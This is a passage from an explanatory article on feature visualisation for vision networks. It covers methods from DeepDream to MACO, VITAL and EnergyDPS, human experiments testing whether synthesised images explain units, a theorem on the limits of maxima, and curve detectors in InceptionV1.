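Olah and his co-authors used this recipe to make pictures for every channel of InceptionV1. Most of their images use the channel objective, which maximises a unit's activations at all positions together, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. Their neuron objective maximises the activation at one position, and the pattern stays within that position's receptive field.

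A third objective comes from DeepDream, a program that Google researchers released in 2015. DeepDream maximises the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a unit with an activation of 5 has five times as much weight in the next step as a unit with an activation of 1. If a cloud in a photograph slightly excites a unit that responds to dog faces, the ascent makes the cloud look more like a dog's face. The images show what a whole layer responds to and are hard to attribute to any one unit. Google later released Lucid, a code library that builds on DeepDream. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced it together with notebooks that anyone can run.

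A single run of gradient ascent shows only one thing that activates a unit, which can be misleading. The picture for unit 143 in mixed4a, one of InceptionV1's middle layers, has two eyes under downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. Olah and his co-authors then made several pictures at once, using a diversity term that penalises similarity between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur, which suggests that the unit responds to fur. The photographs that activated it most were consistent with this interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

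The diversity term penalises the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of two pictures. To compute a Gram matrix, it multiplies the activations of every pair of channels in a layer at each position and adds up the products for each pair. The matrix records which patterns occur together but not where, so moving a dog's head to another corner doesn't count as a difference. Penalising similarity can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

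For unit 9 in the later layer mixed5a, the diverse pictures showed several kinds of ball. For unit 55 in mixed4e, they showed cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious common theme. Olah and his co-authors concluded that single units may not be the right parts of a network to study. They also maximised two units together, and adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black and white mosaic.

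### Image generators as priors

The constraints so far are simple rules about what images look like, but a prior can also come from a second network that has learned this from photographs. Nguyen and co-authors used a generator for this in 2016. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. Theirs took a code of 4,096 numbers and had been trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from CaffeNet's activations. To visualise a unit, they passed the generator's image to the network under study and adjusted the code by following the gradient back through both networks. Each step therefore changed the whole image coherently instead of adjusting pixels separately.

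The pictures had natural colours and whole objects, but they closely resembled the photographs that activated each unit most strongly. The group later added random noise at each step and a learned prior over the codes, which made the pictures more varied.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe activation maximisation in terms of probability. Each step can have three parts: one raises the probability of the chosen class, one makes the image more probable as a photograph, and one adds noise for variety. Leaving out the second part means assuming that all images are equally likely, and the ascent then ends in noise. Using the penalty λ‖x‖² means assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve centred on zero. Using any penalty means assuming something about what images look like, intentionally or not.

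With a weak prior, the image depends more on the unit but also contains noise. A strong prior produces a clear image, but a whiskered face might appear either because the unit detects whiskers or because the generator puts whiskers on every face.

There is some evidence that a generator doesn't hide everything about the network being studied. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs with their colour channels swapped. The generator had learned from ordinary photographs, but the synthesised images still had the swapped colours. In another case, they synthesised images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches with no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network still reported a bird, which confirmed without the generator that the synthesised images had revealed a real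 error.

### Fixing the strengths of the waves: MACO

The 2017 recipe works poorly on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied it to all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). The resulting pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

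MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a collection of natural images and optimises only the phases. This prevents high-frequency noise from building up, because the fine waves can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph. The method then needs only two random changes at each step, cropping and added noise.

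Fel and colleagues made 500 class pictures for each of three networks and tested them on six others. VGG-16 gave the intended label to 90% of the pictures made for a ResNet with MACO, but to only 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe. They also asked 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered, would activate an output unit more. Seeing MACO pictures for that unit made the odds of a correct answer 2.0 to 2.5 times what they were without any pictures. The 2017 pictures gave no significant improvement.

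This study used only output units, each of which stands for a named class. A participant who recognises a peacock can choose the copy where the peacock is visible, without learning anything about how the network detects it. The result may therefore not apply to units inside the network, which don't stand for named classes.

With both of MACO's random changes, cropping and noise, the logit reached 5.1 on one of the transformers. It rose to 8.2 without cropping and to 11.7 without either, but the images moved further from real photographs by both of the measures used. The most natural-looking images are therefore not the ones that activate the unit most strongly. Fel and colleagues add that showing some of what a network has learned may require images that depart from the usual magnitudes. For example, a unit that responds to fine mesh might need more high-frequency energy than an average photograph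 contains.

### Building the image at many resolutions

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) write the image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224, each enlarged to full size, and optimise them all at once. This favours coarse patterns. Suppose a row of four pixels is the sum of a coarse component, which is a single number added to all four pixels, and a fine component, which has a separate number for each. If the gradient with respect to the pixels is (1, 1, 1, 1), the coarse number's gradient is 4 and each fine number's is 1, so with a step size of 0.1 every pixel rises by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), the coarse number's gradient is 0, and each pixel changes by only 0.1. As with the Fourier method, every image remains possible, but the ascent reaches smooth ones sooner.

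Fort and Whitaker optimised images to match a written description rather than to activate a single unit. They measured the match with CLIP, which represents the image and the description each as a list of 512 numbers. In 100 steps, the method produced recognisable volcanoes, street scenes and flags. They conclude that networks trained only to recognise images also contain much of the knowledge needed to make them.

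The evidence consists of sample images, a comparison with versions that lack parts of the method, and a measurement showing that high frequencies fall off as they do in photographs. That last result is weak evidence of what CLIP has learned, since a method that favours coarse patterns would tend to produce it anyway. The comparison is more persuasive, because pixel-by-pixel ascent on the same kind of network gave only noise. Some prompts included terms such as "volumetric lighting" to improve the rendering, and negative weights to keep written words out of the image.

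### Matching real photographs: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses reference images instead of maximising the activation. It collects about 50 of them, either photographs of a class or the image patches that most strongly activate an inner unit. It then changes the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images.

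To compare distributions, the method sorts the values. Suppose a channel has activations of 2, 9 and 4 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 1, 3 and 5 in the reference photographs. The method matches the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, which gives 2, 9 and 4 the targets 1, 5 and 3. The loss is the average squared difference, (1 + 16 + 1)/3 = 6, and its gradient guides the next step. The targets don't depend on where things are in the photographs. Repeated eyes or scraps of fur raise the loss because they produce more high activations than real photographs do.

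For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit under study. Without this weighting, the picture for a unit that detects beaks could include the grass that often surrounds birds.

The table shows how often two networks gave the intended label to class pictures made for ResNet-50. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations.

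| Pictures | ResNet-50 correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

MACO scores much worse here than in the paper that introduced it, which used a different version of ResNet and larger images. Such scores evidently depend heavily on the settings.

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well class pictures matched a word and how well pictures of inner units matched reference images, and to describe pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. In a second study, 42 people did a version of the task with covered photographs. For inner units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. This gap is much smaller than in the ratings, so a picture can be far easier to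 recognise without being much more useful for predicting what the unit will do. The second study covered only nine inner units.

In another experiment, Görgün and her co-authors added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, and CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet-50 still gave the intended label to 99.9% of them. The network under study had not changed, so the change in the pictures came entirely from the references. Synthesising images was originally meant to avoid depending on whatever happens to appear together in photographs, and VITAL gives up part of that advantage.

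Images synthesised to maximise a unit's activation don't always activate it more than natural images do. For 90 inner units of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 ImageNet images that activated each unit most. The synthetic image produced the higher activation in about 26% of comparisons when it was made with MACO, and in about 56% when it was made with VITAL.

### Sampling instead of maximising: EnergyDPS

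In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that searching for a single best image is a mistake. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Similarly, the image that maximises "activation minus penalty" can be unrepresentative of the images that normally excite a unit.

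One proposal is to describe a unit by a distribution of images that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. The solution multiplies the natural probability p(x) of each image by e^(β·a(x)), where β controls how much the activation counts, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are three kinds of image, with natural probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and activations of 0, 2 and 5. With β = 1, their shares become about 30%, 22% and 49%, whereas activation maximisation would show only the third kind.

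Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from this distribution with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, the method predicts the finished image, calculates the gradient of the activation for that prediction, and moves the sample slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a recent vision model, rather than InceptionV1. They used features from a transcoder instead of single units. A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions. Four people and two language models saw sets of four pictures for each of 100 features, without knowing which method had made them. They described what each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. The average human rating was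 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO, at similar average activations. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS.

Matching the activations makes this comparison fairer than most, since EnergyDPS didn't get clearer pictures simply by exciting the features less. But raters can agree on a wrong description, particularly if the diffusion model tends to add the same familiar objects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Their ratings measure whether people see a common theme in the pictures, not whether that theme lets them predict how the feature will respond to a new photograph.

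## Testing whether synthesised images explain a unit

A direct test of synthesised images is to show people the images for a unit and ask them to predict how it will respond to new photographs. Researchers in Tübingen began running such experiments in 2020, using InceptionV1 and the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*. Some of them later studied how a network processes its own visualisations, and how much the most activating image can reveal even in principle.

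### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants two ImageNet photographs, one from those that activate a unit most and one from those that activate it least, and asked which activated the unit strongly. To help them decide, participants saw nine reference images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. The references were either synthesised images or natural exemplars, which are real photographs.

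For instance, if the unit detects stripes, the nine strong references might be full of them, and the participant should choose a zebra over a bowl of soup. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% of the time with natural photographs. Without references, they chose correctly close to 50% of the time. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and her co-authors had included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to help more than the synthesised images.

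A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave 72% for synthesised images and 91% for photographs. The result for synthesised images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, which suggests that neither experiment measured their value very precisely. Photographs did better in both experiments, and also when participants saw only one reference (73% against about 65%). Showing more references and adding the weakly activating ones both helped, and both helped more with photographs.

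People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. The researchers also compared randomly chosen units with units picked for their clear visualisations. The picked units were slightly easier, but the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore gives little support to the suspicion that published pictures come from units that are unusually easy to interpret.

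One objection is that the reference photographs had an unfair advantage, because participants were choosing between two images that were also photographs from the extremes of the same range. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of a unit should show what it does with natural images. That justifies testing people on photographs, but it doesn't show that the participants understood the unit. If the references include several Dalmatians and one of the two photographs is another Dalmatian, a participant can match dog to dog without knowing whether the unit responds to spots, ears or short white fur. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

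### Predicting the effect of covering something

Synthesised images are supposed to help show whether a unit responds to a dog's spots or to the dog itself. If they do, people who have seen them should be better at predicting how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is removed.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthesised images explain a unit's activations. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered in a flat colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

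Each participant saw one kind of reference image, or none. The reference images were synthesised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of the five conditions.

Without references, they were right 60% of the time. Synthesised images raised this to about 67%, and the other three kinds of reference each raised it to 66% or 67%. The gain over no references was statistically significant, but the four kinds did not differ significantly.

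Participants could beat 50% without references because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63% accuracy, and so does choosing the copy whose square hides the least varied patch. With references, participants scored only about four points higher than either rule. Careless crowd workers are unlikely to explain this small gain, since two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher.

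The blurred photographs are the most puzzling case because they show directly which patch is important, yet they helped no more than the other images. Perhaps the task limited how well participants could do with any kind of image. A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part of an image that drives a unit, and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations. Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger.

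Accuracy was much higher when Görgün and colleagues used a version of this task to test VITAL, even with pictures made by the Fourier method, so the percentage evidently depends a great deal on which units and photographs are chosen. The 2021 study's comparison between kinds of reference is more informative, and it gives no evidence that synthesised images are better than photographs at conveying what causes a unit to activate.

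### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used InceptionV1. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and could represent each feature with a separate unit. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which might mean they use more familiar features.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, therefore repeated the test, in which participants choose between two photographs, with nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional design with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and added some for a harder version of the task, for a total of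 767. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for attention and understanding.

With natural exemplars, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. The differences between networks were small and mostly not significant, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on InceptionV1. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret and, with synthesised images, were if anything harder.

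Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks on which Zimmermann and colleagues tested them. They left out the two transformers because they knew of no sound way to make visualisations for those models. The comparison between networks is less reliable for synthesised images than for photographs, because earlier researchers had tuned the 2017 recipe on InceptionV1. To compensate, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each unit, and made sure that every synthesised image activated its unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

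A ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training stood out from the other networks. In adversarial training, a network learns to classify images correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly. Participants did significantly better with this network's synthesised images than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but still much worse than with photographs.

The 80% accuracy was for an easier case, in which the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers also tested less extreme photographs. At the first level of difficulty, the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does, but about 12,000 of the collection's 1.2 million photographs activate it more. This small change brought accuracy with synthesised images close to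 50%. Accuracy with natural exemplars also fell steeply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

These milder images might have excited the unit for a different reason from the references, which would make the question unfair. The researchers checked the distributions of activations for signs of this and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme images. But several causes can still produce a single hump if their activations overlap, as they easily could in a unit that responds to cats and, more weakly, to cars. If that is the reason for the drop, the top references also failed, because they showed only part of what excites the unit.

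Most people who have seen the images that activate a unit most strongly can recognise another that activates it very strongly. But they can say little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, which make up almost all of the network's input.

Testing people is also expensive, since covering all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a 2024 follow-up, replaces the participants with a program that measures how similar each of the two photographs looks to the references and chooses accordingly. Its scores correlate highly with people's, which suggests that judging visual similarity is enough to do the task. That was the worry about the Dalmatians.

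Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ask more of their participants, who have to predict where in a new image a feature will respond and describe what it represents. The study covers six vision transformers, and its features come from sparse autoencoders instead of single units.

### Do visualisations take the same route through the network?

The results so far could mean only that the participants were bad at reading strange pictures that the network responds to as good examples. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, took people out of the comparison. They reasoned that if a visualisation for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units leading to the cat logit as photographs of cats do.

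They tested this on InceptionV1, using visualisations of class logits because it is clear what these outputs should respond to. At each layer they listed the activations that two images produced and calculated the Spearman correlation between the lists, which compares only the order of the values. If one photograph gives activations of 9, 4, 2 and 0 and another gives 30, 12, 5 and 1, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. A visualisation that gives 2, 9, 0 and 4 has a correlation of 0 with the first photograph.

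The researchers then rescaled the results so that a score of 1 means a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them only as much as photographs of other classes do. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, a cat visualisation resembles a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The score rose only in the last third.

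Synthesised images look odd, but ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain why they scored badly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from outside ImageNet, including a collection with no objects from ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same kind of object still resembled each other far more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

The result should be read with caution, because the check covered only ten classes and one network. Geirhos and his co-authors accept that a low score in the earliest layers matters little, since a picture can show a cat convincingly in the wrong colours. Scores there are also unreliable, because two photographs of cats have only slightly more in common at that stage than photographs of a cat and a pizza. In a few layers the gap was so small that the researchers left them out. Low scores in the middle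 layers are a more serious problem, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should contain.

A larger gap in the evidence concerns units inside the network, which most published visualisations show instead of class logits. A picture for a unit in an early or middle layer passes through fewer layers, but the check does not establish whether it takes an unusual route through them.

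Passing the check would not prove a visualisation right, either. Geirhos et al. imagine a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. The network would process a realistic synthesised image of a cow in a meadow much as it processes the photographs, so the image would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. Methods that match the statistics of real photographs, such as VITAL, seem particularly likely to produce such images.

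### What the maximum leaves open

Geirhos and his co-authors also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. This raises the question of what we can reliably infer from visualisations of an unaltered network.

Activation maximisation looks for the input at which a function is highest. Some researchers also look for the lowest. Knowing both points, and the values there, still leaves the rest of the function open. Two simple functions of one number x between 0 and 1 illustrate this:

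| x | x¹⁰ | 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let x be the contrast of a striped pattern, and let the two functions be the activations of two units. Both activations increase with x throughout, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The units therefore have identical visualisations, with full-contrast stripes for the maximum and a blank image for the minimum. But the first unit's activation stays near 0 until the contrast is very high, while the second's is already close to 1 at low contrast.

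Someone who has only the visualisations must make the same prediction for both units. At x = 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.499 for both units, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. They can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum, because the answer is different for each unit.

*Don't trust your eyes* proves that this problem is general. For any unit, and any rule that predicts its responses from its highest and lowest points, there is another unit with the same two points for which the rule is wrong on some input by at least half the distance between minimum and maximum. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that, so the visualisations guarantee no improvement over a guess that ignores the image. This remains true even if the unit's function is known to be a neural network, piecewise linear (as in a network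 with ReLUs) or monotonically increasing.

The stronger assumption that the curve never bends downwards rules out the second function in the table, but still allows both f(x) = x and f(x) = x¹⁰. At x = 0.7, these give 0.7 and 0.028, so the easier question still can't be answered.

A limit on steepness rules out more possibilities. If the activation can't change faster than x, it has to climb at the maximum rate all the way to get from 0 to 1, so it must follow the straight line. The outputs of networks that resist adversarial examples tend to change less steeply with the pixels. This might partly explain why participants in the 2023 experiment did better with synthesised images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, though nobody has tested the connection directly.

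A related prediction is that people should do better with units that are closer to linear, if simpler functions are easier to understand from their maximum. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 that people had already judged in the 2023 experiment. They started gradient ascent from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were somewhat easier for people, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to how well people did. The researchers call the evidence for the prediction preliminary.

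The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that every unit has a misleading partner, but not that training often produces one. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but nobody knows how often this happens, and Geirhos and his co-authors leave the question open. The human experiments are consistent with the theorem, because people can be right about the units that training produces even though nothing guarantees it. Their accuracy was 82% on extreme photographs and close to 50% on slightly milder ones, which is roughly what one would expect if synthesised images reveal how a unit behaves near its maximum but not in the middle of its range.

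The researchers note that the theorem extends to natural exemplars, since two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ everywhere else. The same reasoning applies to any finite set of observations. Measuring a unit on a million photographs doesn't determine its response to the next one unless the function is smooth or simple in some way. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer photographs to visualisations. It does support measuring activations throughout a unit's range and stating which assumptions allow a conclusion about inputs that weren't measured.

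### Units that respond to something missing

When two units share a maximum, often one has an inhibitory connection that the other lacks. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study units that encode the absence of a concept, which they define as units whose activation falls when that concept is added to the image.

Suppose s measures how strongly an image shows the features of an Irish setter, and p how strongly it shows those of a Sussex spaniel, a similar dog, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One unit computes ReLU(2s − 3p) and another computes ReLU(2s). Gradient ascent on either unit produces a picture of a setter, though on the first it also removes any spaniel features. When both sets of features are fully present, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. The first unit partly detects the absence of a spaniel, but the only sign of this in its visualisation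 is that there is no spaniel, which is also true of nearly every other picture.

Hesse and colleagues also look for the image with the lowest activation, as *Feature Visualization* did earlier. They measure the activation before the ReLU, which would otherwise hide the difference between an image that suppresses the unit and one that merely fails to excite it. For the first unit in the example, the minimum is −3, at s = 0 and p = 1, and the picture shows a spaniel.

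They first tried the idea on a small hand-built network modelled on a motion detector in the fruit fly. The detector responds to rightward movement only if nothing is moving left. The most activating input showed rightward movement, and only the least activating input revealed that leftward movement inhibits the response.

They then looked for the same effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation afterwards.

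| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, a small patch in a corner removed most of the activation, while a random patch removed about a tenth. The drop was smaller in the transformer, and random patches produced a good part of it. The inhibition often seems to help the network make fine distinctions. For example, one unit that mattered for the class "Border collie" responded to Border collies, and patches showing Leonbergers suppressed it. The evidence for this pattern is a few illustrated cases, and Hesse and colleagues don't say what share of units follow it.

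Overlooking absences can have practical consequences. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, had a colourful patch next to it. A network trained with a standard correction, which penalises using the patch as evidence for "benign", still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch beside them correctly, because it had learned to treat the patch as evidence against "malignant". Penalising both uses raised this to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as a network that had never seen the biased photographs.

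Borowski's experiments had already suggested that the low end of a unit's activation range matters. Participants did better when they also saw weakly activating reference images, and three of them said these had been important to their decisions.

### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of these results, because they see the pictures as a way to form hypotheses about a unit, which other methods then have to test. *Feature Visualization* called the technique one building block among several and said it would never be enough alone. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always looking at photographs as well.

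The human experiments don't contradict this, because they measured how well people predict activations, not how good their hypotheses are. A synthesised image can suggest something that photographs hide, as when varied images synthesised for an apparent dog-head detector all had fur in common. But photographs also suggest hypotheses and are easier to obtain, and in the 2021 experiment a mixture of the two was no more useful than either alone. And if synthesised images only suggest hypotheses, a striking image is not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

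Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, automate the testing. Their program collects the photographs that activate a unit most, crops them to the region responsible and sorts the crops into groups. For each group, CLIP picks the best-fitting descriptions from a fixed list. An image generator then makes pictures from each description, and the program counts how many of them activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs. An arbitrary photograph would exceed that threshold about 1% of the time.

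For one unit in an 18-layer ResNet, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both looked like plausible labels from the photographs. Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the unit, compared with 98% of those of curly coats, so "small round beards" was probably wrong.

The average rate across units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 was 86%, against 58% for the best earlier labelling method. Much of that lead comes from the scoring, because the program discards labels that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification step the rate was 73%, which is still a clear improvement and a fairer measure of how good the proposed labels are.

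However, a high rate doesn't prove that a label is right. If a unit responds to fur, pictures generated from the word "dog" will activate it almost every time, because generated dogs have fur. The test can rule out a label whose pictures don't activate the unit, but it can't distinguish the feature that matters from others the generator usually draws with it, such as a bird from the branch it sits on. It also doesn't show what else might activate the unit equally well. Answering those questions requires varying one property of the images at a time and examining the weights, as in the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1.

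## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers at OpenAI spent months on ten units of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, varying images one property at a time and then tracing the weights that produce the response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the three claims behind the project and called these claims speculative. They proposed that networks consist of features people can understand, each corresponding to a unit or a combination of units in a layer. They also proposed that the weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

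Curves were a good test of the first two claims. Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that any unit really detects ears or cars. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, and it is easy to draw one with a known angle and radius. The ten units are in mixed3b, an early layer, so only a few layers of weights separate them from the pixels.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) claimed that these units respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, and that they do so across many sizes, colours and textures. They also claimed that the units have no important second function and together cover every orientation.

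### From the strongest images to the weakest

Every feature visualisation of the ten units showed curves, even with a diversity term. A unit that responded about equally to curves and to something else would probably have produced images of both. But visualisations show only what activates a unit most strongly, so the researchers examined unit 379 across its full range of activations.

Unit 379's value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. The highest values came from images with a curve like the one in the visualisation. Weakly positive values came from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. If the unit had a weaker second function, a different kind of image would have appeared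 somewhere in this range.

Many of the images that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. Multiplying each activation in the layer below, mixed3a, by its weight gives its exact contribution to the unit's value before the ReLU. The images that the researchers synthesised from these contributions traced the curves in the photographs.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well, and strong activations came reliably from curves. But strong activations are very rare, and after allowing for how often each activation level occurs, the researchers found that most of the images labelled as curves excited the unit weakly or not at all. They attribute this partly to labelling errors.

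"Curve Detectors" argues that frequency alone is a poor measure of importance, and weights each activation by its size. An activation of 1,000 that occurs once in 1,000 images then counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

The other 45% is harder to explain. The synthesised images showed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. However, the unit's largest weights lie along a curve, so multiplying by them might produce a curved picture from many textures without curves.

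### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The researchers drew their own curves so that they could vary orientation and radius, which aren't labelled in photographs. The best drawings raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Activation depended strongly on orientation, much less on radius and hardly at all on colour. Each unit responded to tighter curves over a wider range of orientations, because a tighter curve turns through more directions, and a full circle turns through all of them.

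The units also respond a little to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. To check this, the researchers drew pairs of straight lines meeting at a corner. A unit responded when either line ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the two lines together came closest to that curve. Rounding off the corner raised the peak response further, which suggests that the unit detects more than edges.

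In another experiment, researchers rotated photographs that excited one unit and recorded the activations of the whole family. As a photograph turned, the first unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit with the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. However, the family leaves two large gaps at the top of the circle of orientations and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units in the layer, which respond to curves at two different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

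The drawings also showed that even genuine curve detectors can be easy to fool, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile and suspect that changes to individual pixels could disturb them even more.

### Reading the weights between two units

All of these tests examine only the unit's inputs and outputs, whereas the weights show how it produces its response. To interpret the weights, the researchers labelled the units in the layer below with their feature visualisations. A positive weight at a given position means that the earlier feature excites the later unit when it appears there, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the unit.

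For example, Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in mixed4c that responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with invented weights:

```
 from "window"       from "wheel"
  2   2   2          -1  -1  -1
  0   0   0           0   0   0
 -1  -1  -1           2   0   2
```

Suppose a car has a window at the top centre and wheels in the two bottom corners, each with an activation of 1. The weighted sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the car is upside down, the sum is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the ReLU changes to 0. A unit that detected only the presence of car parts would have the same positive weight at every position and would respond equally to both orientations.

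The curve detectors connect to earlier detectors through 5×5 grids of weights. In the grid from a simpler curve detector in mixed3a with the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. A short piece of curve in roughly the right direction excites the unit at each point along the arc. In the grid from a detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If the earlier detector is slightly rotated, the weights are often larger on the side of the arc that it fits better. The whole pattern rotates with the preferred orientation of the curve detector.

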